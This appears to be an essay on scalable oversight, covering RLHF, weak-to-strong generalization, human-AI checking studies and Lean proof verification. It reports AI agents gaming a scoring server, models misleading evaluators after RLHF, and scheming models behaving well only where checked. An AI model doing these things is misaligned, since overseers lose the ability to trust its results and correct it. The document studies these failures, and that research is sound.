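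Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That situation is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

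Given the critique, the reading results are poor evidence of how often RLHF produces misleading models. But the evaluators had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers. The critique weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment were also cut short, but Chandna's team would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect.

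Other evidence suggests that RLHF can change how assistants mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured harm by the decisions people made after consulting an assistant in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, vague wording misled people less, but paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) did more harm. A reviewer who checks a paltering answer sentence by sentence will find no false statements.

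### A cue that radiologists can't see

With enough time, Wen's evaluators could have read the whole passage or tested the program more thoroughly. Extra time doesn't help when a model relies on information that people can't perceive.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. The networks scored 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still worked on images from other hospitals.

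The team looked for an explanation that a doctor would recognize. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Blacking out any one part of a chest X-ray made little difference, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole. Networks also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

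Suppose a diagnostic network reports that a chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who sees signs of pneumonia can overrule it. But the radiologist can't tell whether the patient's race influenced the report, because the cue to race isn't visible to them in the image and the network could answer "normal" with or without using it. The report may even be correct for this patient.

The influence could show up only across many patients. If the network were more likely to call Black patients healthy, it would miss more disease among them, and a hospital could find this by comparing error rates between groups. This comparison requires a record of each patient's race and a reliable diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend audits by race, sex and age, and want image collections to include self-reported race where possible. Pierson's team also needed records of race to check the knee network.

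A network that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it in a diagnosis. Gichoya's team cites earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men, but their study didn't test for such disparities. The ability to detect race may also vary with the type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between institutions. The researchers concluded that those networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

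### People helped by an unreliable model

The best evidence against a strict oversight ceiling comes from people who question a model instead of just reading its answer. In 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Samuel Bowman gave people a chatbot that was often wrong and asked them to get reliable answers out of it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering school, university and professional subjects. Another answered four-option questions about stories from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Each group answered 100 questions with the chatbot and a different 100 without it.

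| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others restarted the conversation and asked again to see whether the answer changed.

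The study was small, with five people in each group, and the team excluded the best performer in each because that person had outscored the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. When a group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

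A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the exam result. If people either knew an answer or guessed among four options, a score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had used that knowledge and copied the model on the rest, they would have scored

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

or 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that they achieved. On the reading questions the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score. Those participants could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the story, so some of them were probably checking its answers. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions people can't answer, which is generous, so it may understate how much checking took place.

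Knowing some answers that the model lacks is useful but different from spotting the model's errors, and the advantage shrinks as models learn more. Recchia's team therefore tested 192 people on questions they probably couldn't answer themselves. The participants knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. Showing them its arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

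Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The form of the help also matters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged COVID-19 claims after hearing either two AI systems argue opposite sides or one system argue for a single answer. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When only one system argued, the accuracy of people who held mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions that require expertise about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised their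 accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

Developers can also train the model to be easier to check. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), a talk on work at OpenAI, described a model that learned to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a small verifier model would judge correct. A second, "sneaky" model produced wrong solutions meant to pass the verifier. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged correctness faster and more accurately. When the team trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy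 fell. But the easily checked model solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training.

### Approving and correcting

Someone who approves every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will correct none of the model's errors. Studies that report only overall accuracy can miss this.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured approval and correction separately. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as recognizing deceptive behaviour and unsafe plans, and took the most common answer among three people as the group's. In one test, Google's Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, leaving people to review these and answer the others. The study's percentages work out to roughly these numbers per 1,000 questions:

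| | People alone | People with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 634 that Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
| Right, of the 366 that Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| Right overall | 625 | 645 |

With help, people were right slightly more often overall, but they avoided about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. The help replaced some of their random errors with errors they shared with the model.

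In another form of help, people saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in random order. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups were right 36.7% of the time without this help and 20.6% with it. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of the three was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. The study compared conditions without isolating their effects, so it didn't establish that the help caused these differences, but the drop was similar for both forms of help.

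Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted mistakes in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with that output. The experts caught 44% of the planted mistakes and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. That is far better than chance ($\Delta$ = 0.34), but it may not be good enough for correcting labels.

Suppose that a model has labelled 1,000 items yes or no and that 100 of the labels are wrong. Reviewers with these rates, whose every objection reverses a label, would repair 44 of the wrong labels and spoil 90 of the right ones. The number of wrong labels would rise from 100 to 146. If $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong labels that reviewers catch and $f$ the share of right ones that they object to, relabelling reduces the number of errors only if

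$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

When a model is right 90% of the time, reversing every label that reviewers dispute improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong label as to a right one. The experts were 4.4 times as likely, so reversing every label they disputed would help only if more than about 19% of the labels were wrong. Their approval is evidence that a label is right as long as this ratio is above 1.

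When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer who correctly rejects one must still find the right one. Reviewers must also act on their doubts, and *EduPanel* suggests that its experts often recognized a problem without changing their own ratings.

Retraining a model on corrected answers has the same limitation, because the corrections cover only the answers that somebody disputed. Any wrong answer that reviewers approved returns to the training data as an example of a good answer, and sending it back to the same reviewers is unlikely to help if they all overlook that kind of mistake. Radiologists could relabel every X-ray they thought a network had misread without removing its use of a racial cue, since they would keep any label that looked right to them.

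A different checker can bring such errors to people's attention. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking mathematics, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints from OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes once the tool had pointed them out, and the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a proof drafted by GPT-6 Pro. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it.

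## Does surpassing the labellers make oversight easier or harder?

A model that surpasses its labellers makes fewer mistakes than they do, but people may be unable to spot the ones that remain. Whether oversight has improved depends on where those mistakes occur and why the model makes them.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks. People can do 60 of them. They can't do another 15 but can tell whether an answer is right, as someone might follow a proof they couldn't have written. They can therefore check 75 tasks. They can neither do nor check the remaining 25. Ansh, a researcher who discussed weak-to-strong generalization on LessWrong, divides tasks into the same three groups.

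The table compares four models, assuming that people catch every error on the tasks they can check.

| The model is right on | Errors | People catch | People miss | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 tasks people can do | 40 | 15 | 25 | 37.5% |
| All 75 tasks people can check | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| The 60, plus 15 that people can't check | 25 | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| All 75, plus 15 that people can't check | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

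The model in the top row is only as good as people, and the one in the bottom row is much better. From the top row to the bottom, the number of undetected errors falls from 25 to 10, while the share of errors that people detect falls from 37.5% to zero. Someone who saw only the detection rate would think that oversight had collapsed.

The middle rows show two kinds of improvement. A model that gets better at the 15 tasks people can check but not do stops making errors they would have caught anyway. This saves them work, but they still miss 25 errors. They can oversee a superhuman model on those 15 tasks as easily as a weak one. Surpassing people makes a difference to oversight only on the 25 tasks they can't check, where it reduces the number of errors they miss. Reviewers can't see this improvement. The second and fourth models look identical to them, because both get all 75 checkable tasks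 right and reviewers can't judge the other 25.

The fourth model makes no errors on the 75 tasks that people can check, but it is wrong on 40% of the other 25. Its perfect record would show with 95% confidence that its overall error rate was below about 4% only if the 75 tasks had been chosen at random.

If its errors are accidental, the fourth model is still the one to choose, because ten undetected errors should do less harm than 25 of the same kind. But errors can also be concentrated on uncheckable tasks because the model was trained on people's approval, which removes the errors they notice and can leave or even encourage the rest, as in the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. A scheming model, one that hides its aims from its developers, might even choose which errors to make. Ten chosen errors would do more harm than 25 accidental ones if each did more than two and a half times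 the damage. The perfect record on checkable tasks would be little reassurance, since a model that behaved well only where people could check would have the same record.

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes how an honest attempt to make a model truthful could fail silently. If developers reward true statements, and the model can predict fairly well which claims their workers are likely to check, it may learn to tell the truth only in those claims. The model would then look more trustworthy than it was.

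### From one ceiling to the other

Four inferences lead from a claim about learning to a claim about checking, or back again. Each holds only under a further condition.

| Inference | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Labels cap what the model learns, so people can check it | The model's errors all fall on tasks that people can check |
| The model has surpassed its labels, so labels don't limit oversight | People can check the tasks it still gets wrong, or something besides their judgement exposes the errors |
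| People can't check it, so a model can't learn it | People's verdicts are the model's only information about the answer |
| People can check it, so a model can learn it | The model sometimes gets the answer right and has enough capacity and training to build on that |

People could also check a superhuman model if all its errors fell on checkable tasks, so the cap on learning doesn't explain why oversight works in the top row. A capped model may still attempt work that nobody can judge, as the first model in the example does on 25 tasks. It may also share its labellers' misconceptions, in which case they will approve its wrong answers.

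When a student model surpasses its labels, the labels can even become worse than useless for checking the student. Suppose a weak supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a student trained on its labels is right on 70, and the two give the same answer on 80.

| | Supervisor agrees | Supervisor disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 55 | 15 |
| Student wrong | 25 | 5 |

If the supervisor reviewed the student by comparing answers, it would object to 5 of the 30 wrong answers (17%) and 15 of the 70 right ones (21%). $\Delta$, the first rate minus the second, is negative, so an objection is slight evidence that the student is right. If their errors had been independent, the supervisor would have objected to 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. The student has surpassed its supervisor but copied many of the supervisor's mistakes, which comparing answers can't reveal.

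These numbers are invented, but Burns and colleagues found that students consistently agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. With the figures above, $\Delta$ turns negative once agreement exceeds 75%. A person who can judge answers better than they can produce them would do better than this supervisor. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only the student's accuracy, so it doesn't show how well either supervisor judges answers.

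Models can learn things that people are poor at checking. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested models and neuroscientists on pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered findings. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% at picking out the real one, while the experts averaged 63.4%. The experts did better than chance, so people can check these predictions to some extent. The models had learned from text, without needing an expert to approve each prediction, and the correct answers came from the published findings.

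The study also found that questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others (a correlation of 0.75), but had little to do with the ones that were hard for experts (0.15). A second model checking the first may therefore miss many of its errors, while a person who is less accurate overall might notice some of them.

Being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee that a model can learn to produce it. A checker can reward a right answer only after the model has given one. If a model gets a problem right once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts give it only a 1% chance of earning any reward.

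In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, all of which public benchmarks could score. Even so, the agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). Each method had only about half an hour of training on one GPU, so more training might have closed more of the gap.

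### Writers who make both claims

One can consistently believe that models can surpass people and that people will struggle to check them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made both points within four months in 2023.

In March, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that a model trained to predict the next word might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that to predict what people write, a model has to work out the thoughts and feelings behind it. If asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, the model might then extrapolate from ordinary people to a person who doesn't exist. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He offered no experiment in support, and Cunningham's examples from later that year are more specific about where the extra ability would come from.

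In the same interview, Sutskever called researchers' understanding of their models "still quite rudimentary". Asked what would explain AI having little economic value by 2030, he named unreliability, which would leave people double-checking every answer.

That July, Sutskever and Jan Leike launched a team at OpenAI to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states that people won't be able to supervise such systems reliably, so methods like RLHF won't scale to them. This is consistent with what Sutskever had told Patel, because the team's problem could arise only if some training method could take models beyond human ability.

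Bowman lists the two points separately. One is that human performance doesn't limit what language models can do. They learn from more than 10,000 times as many words as a person ever encounters, and reinforcement learning can teach them to give answers that people find helpful but have never demonstrated. The other is that nobody can reliably steer them. Training can't guarantee that a model will behave well in every situation, or even try to.

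Bowman also argues that greater ability makes models both easier and harder to control. More capable models understand human concepts better, so they more often learn what their trainers intended. But they are also better at recognizing when they are in training, and may learn to behave as expected only then. Bowman cites a finding that models more readily endorse common misconceptions when the user seems less educated, which is when the user is probably least likely to object.

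Other texts use one word for both problems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) opens by asking how humans can supervise a superhuman model, then measures success by how far a student surpasses its weak supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls a similar experiment a proxy for scalable oversight. In this literature, "supervise" often means "supply the training labels", and the measure fits the question in that sense. A reader who takes it to mean "check" could easily conclude that these experiments show people can check a stronger model, which neither text claims.

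### An answer key that the labellers lacked

Whenever researchers have found a model outperforming its labellers, they had a way to score both without relying on the labellers. Guan's team had the correct digits, and Zhang's team could test its model against Stockfish.

Burns's team used true labels to train most of its weak supervisors and to calculate every performance gap recovered (PGR) score. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues say that true labels "would not be available in our target setting", where superhuman models solve tasks that people can't evaluate. The team also used true labels while developing its methods, but kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of that process.

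Burns and colleagues also measured how much true labels help in deciding when to stop training, before students copy too many errors. On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with true labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than choosing it with weak labels, and 15 points higher than training to the end. They call using true labels this way cheating and don't count it as a method. When student and supervisor differed greatly in size, the term that rewarded confident disagreement reduced the benefit of stopping with true labels instead of weak ones from about 15 points to 5.

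Knowing how accurate the weak labels are isn't enough to predict how well a student trained on them will do. Burns's team made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. In one set the wrong labels were on random questions, in another on the longest questions, and in a third on the questions the strong model answered correctly with the most confidence. Students trained on these sets performed very differently.

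Some newer methods use known answers from a different task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model knows an answer. When the classifier predicts that it does, training uses the strong model's own label instead of the weak one. The classifier learns from other datasets with known answers, as does the trust network built by Uzunoğlu and colleagues. This is useful when people can check one task but not another, provided that what the classifier learned on the first holds on the second.

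A strong model can sometimes identify the most reliable of its supervisors without true labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, several weak models supplied the labels, and the strong model typically gave the most weight to the best of them, though it had no information about their performance. The researchers, however, needed true labels to determine that the weighting was good.

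Theory can replace an answer key only by assuming something about the truth. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, which can be measured without knowing the right answers. But the squared-error version of this result assumes that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai's two-world example breaks that assumption, and the student does better than the teacher in one world and worse in the other, even though the two disagree by the same amount in both.

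### Claude works on the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model (about four billion parameters) on the labels of a weak one (about half a billion). The agents raised the PGR to nearly 1, with help from a hidden answer key. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns's student models had done worst.

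Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea, and they shared findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap. The comparison favours the agents, who could invent methods and had far more working hours, but the improvement is still very large.

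One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate true from false. It gave more weight to weak labels that fitted the pattern, then adjusted the model so that it preferred the same reply in either order. None of these steps uses a true label. Burns's team had suggested this kind of consistency as something researchers could measure without true labels.

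But the agents needed the answer key to learn which methods worked. The researchers had moved the labels from the agents' workspaces to a scoring server, where an agent could submit predictions and receive a PGR any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods instead of to judge the final choice. People supervising a superhuman model on tasks they couldn't check would have no such server.

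The agents also gamed the score. Some found patterns in the data that revealed answers without the weak model's help, some kept the results of lucky runs, and some used the scores to learn about the hidden labels. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ways around it. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Anthropic concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they can't tamper with and people to inspect their results and methods.

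Wen's team could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But the team expects that agents optimizing only for a score will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

The agents' two best methods were then tested on tasks they hadn't been developed for. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, which was much less on code.

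In a last test, the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested on the production system. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out enough of what Sonnet already knew, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose. Scoring the result showed that a high PGR on small models did not predict success on a large one.

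For the follow-up published that August, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where a benchmark can be used to tell whether a fix has worked. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research can be dangerous when fallible people have to judge it, because they may miss its errors.

In one part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. Diario TI reports that it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic notes that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

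### Can good generalization replace checking?

Some researchers hope to train AI models on tasks that people can judge and have what the models learn carry over to tasks that people can't. If it did so reliably, people would need to check less of the models' work, just as they don't check everything a trusted colleague does.

Surpassing the labellers could make oversight easier because a capable model may need little teaching. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so flawed labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out.

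Leike gave another reason in the 2024 talk, which is that there are eventually no known correct answers to check against. At some point there will be no better expert to hire, and nobody wants to run an agent's plan just to find out whether it harms people. Leike described the most extreme version of the approach as collecting some human feedback and hoping for the best. Leike had been sceptical, but wanted to see the experiment.

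In the 100-task example, a model that was also right on all 25 uncheckable tasks would need no checking. But people would have to know that it was. If $e_c$ is the model's error rate on tasks that people can check and $e_u$ its rate on the others, its overall error rate is

$$0.75\,e_c + 0.25\,e_u$$

Checking measures only $e_c$. Claiming that a model generalizes dependably means claiming that $e_u$ is also low, which requires separate evidence.

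Burns and colleagues similarly write that strong benchmark results alone won't justify the trust that high-stakes uses require. Researchers also need to understand when and why a method works, and the team lists as an open question whether anyone can estimate a model's errors on new tasks without labels. The team's plan also assumes that models that have only been pretrained aren't deceptive and that concepts such as honesty come naturally to them, though the team says these assumptions may be false.

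There is some evidence against relying on generalization. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that poor generalization might help explain why models did better on tests than in real use. The agents' methods that failed to carry over to code or to Sonnet 4 are similar evidence, though about training methods rather than models.

Ansh proposes testing generalization on a subject that is hard but checkable. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as making advanced AI safe, but people have become much better at judging such protocols, perhaps only because they have worked on them for longer. Developers could train a model on cryptography with good labels and rely on the skill carrying over to safety research. Ansh expects generalizing between subjects of similar difficulty to be easier than generalizing from simple problems to hard ones. Developers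 could also withhold the good labels and use them to test weak supervision on the model they plan to deploy.

That would be a good test for accidental errors. But a scheming model could probably tell cryptography from safety research and behave well only on the first. Ansh describes a harsher test, in which one team secretly alters the model to undermine a training method and another has to show that the method still works. This may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internal activity, since the first team can rearrange that activity in ways a real scheming model probably couldn't. Ansh doesn't see how to become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model, but doesn't consider this fatal.

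Leike is more optimistic and argues that getting models to use their full abilities would solve much of the problem of deception. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, a monitor that used all its abilities should catch an agent of similar size. An agent that used all its abilities on its assigned task would also have no capacity left for plotting, although Leike concedes that it could behave well almost always while waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave. Both arguments depend on knowing that a model is using its full abilities, which is hard to establish on tasks without known correct answers.

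Leike suggests a partial substitute. Researchers can take an answer of unknown quality and add a flaw to it, as the contractors did with code for CriticGPT. The altered version is almost certainly worse than the original, so they can test whether a monitor detects the flaw. They can also train a model to deceive them and test whether their defences detect it. In both cases they know what the fault is because they planted it, but they can test only for the kinds of fault that they, or the models they train to attack their defences, can produce.

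## Can a system exceed human ability and still be checked?

When researchers plant a fault, they know the right verdict before the monitor gives one. Some tasks can be checked without anyone knowing the verdict in advance. The rules of Go determine who won a game between two programs that no human could beat, and a computer can verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. These checks don't depend on a reviewer understanding the answer, so a system can be far better than people and still be checked, although each check covers less than it seems to.

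### Game results

AlphaZero plays moves that professionals struggle to explain, but someone who knows only how to score a finished game can verify that it wins. A win doesn't show whether any particular move was good, since a program can win despite a blunder. It also doesn't show how the program would do against an opponent unlike those it has played.

This matters because a win rate is an average. If a share $p_o$ of a program's games are against opponent $o$, and the program beats that opponent with probability $w_o$, its win rate is

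$$W = \sum_o p_o\,w_o$$

Suppose one game in 1,000 is against someone who knows a trick that always beats the system. The trick lowers the system's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained attacking programs to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers won most of their games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat them. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness. Researchers later tried to repair it, for example by training KataGo on the attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat the program.

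All of those defeats were scored correctly under the rules of Go. The earlier tests missed the weakness because of the opponents used, which people choose because the rules don't specify them. People also decide whether a program should aim to win, and one that teaches beginners wouldn't.

### Measured outcomes

Outside games, the closest equivalent to a final score is a measurement of what happened, such as the pain reports that made it possible to see what radiologists' grades had left out. A measurement can support a prediction even when nobody can justify the reasoning behind the prediction. Physicists rely on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework for modern particle physics, because its predictions match their data. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, many of them saw little need for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound.

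Measurements can't show what nobody recorded, or what would have happened if a doctor had chosen a different treatment. They are also a slow way to rule out rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that a system harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 patients in a row without such a harm. Somebody also has to choose which outcome to measure, what to compare it with and how long to wait, and a trial that stops after six weeks won't find a side effect that takes a year to appear.

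For a few problems in mathematics, a computer can test the answer directly. It can often check a claimed counterexample, for instance. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the vast majority of open problems call for a proof of a general statement. A computer could confirm such a statement for the first trillion numbers without proving it. Even when an answer can be tested, the test may be unreliable. In July 2026, the maintainers of one collection removed two problems because the checking programs couldn't be trusted to recognize a correct solution.

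### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians had reached the limits of human checking long before AI wrote proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and declared themselves 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer. It ended in 2014 and, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), took about 20 years of human labour.

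A formal proof spells out an argument so completely that a computer can check each step against the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the checker that mathematicians use most, a large part of the software translates what the author typed, shortcuts included, into a minimal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step in that language. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Only the kernel has to be right, and it applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof.

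$\Delta$ measured how much more often human reviewers reject wrong answers than right ones. It is close to 1 for the kernel, which rejects practically every invalid formal proof and accepts practically every valid one. It stays close to 1 when the author becomes more capable or more persuasive, whereas Wen's evaluators struggled in that situation.

The largest test of this kind of checking came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Retraction Watch, as cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about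 OpenAI's AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's kernel won't accept a step that depends on one. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the mistake, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

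Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reports. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, which make up more than half of the total. His concern has a precedent. When Google DeepMind graded 200 AI-written solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites this figure as a reason for wanting formal proofs. OpenAI's newer model presumably does much better, but without a check nobody can tell which of its papers are wrong.

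Buzzard lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? And does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard describes how hard the second question can be to answer, even though it sounds trivial. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean and asked Buzzard to look at it. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on that. Checking a proof may therefore require a computer from the company that produced it, even if anyone can run the check in principle.

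Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. According to Xataka, the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Dozens of people compiled it, and a separate tool confirmed that it proved the intended formal statement. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

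The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. Lean has had bugs, including one that could have let it accept a false proof. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. All the versions that people tried accepted the Riemann proof.

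### Is it the right theorem?

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, documents many that went wrong in translation. One of Erdős's problems defines a function $f(n)$ and asks whether

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{f(n)}{n} = \infty$$

Erdős asked whether the ratio $f(n)/n$ exceeds every bound as $n$ grows. In the Lean version of the problem, a misplaced bracket put "$=\infty$" inside the limit, which changed the question to whether the ratio is itself infinite for arbitrarily large $n$. The answer to that question is no, because a ratio of two whole numbers is always finite, but this doesn't settle Erdős's question. An AI could have proved the Lean version false in a few lines, and Lean would have correctly accepted the proof.

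Some mistranslations do less harm because they make a statement false, and then no proof of it will compile. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Errors that make a theorem easier are more worrying. An audit of 100 statements from the DeepMind collection found 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and proving the other three might earn credit for a weaker result.

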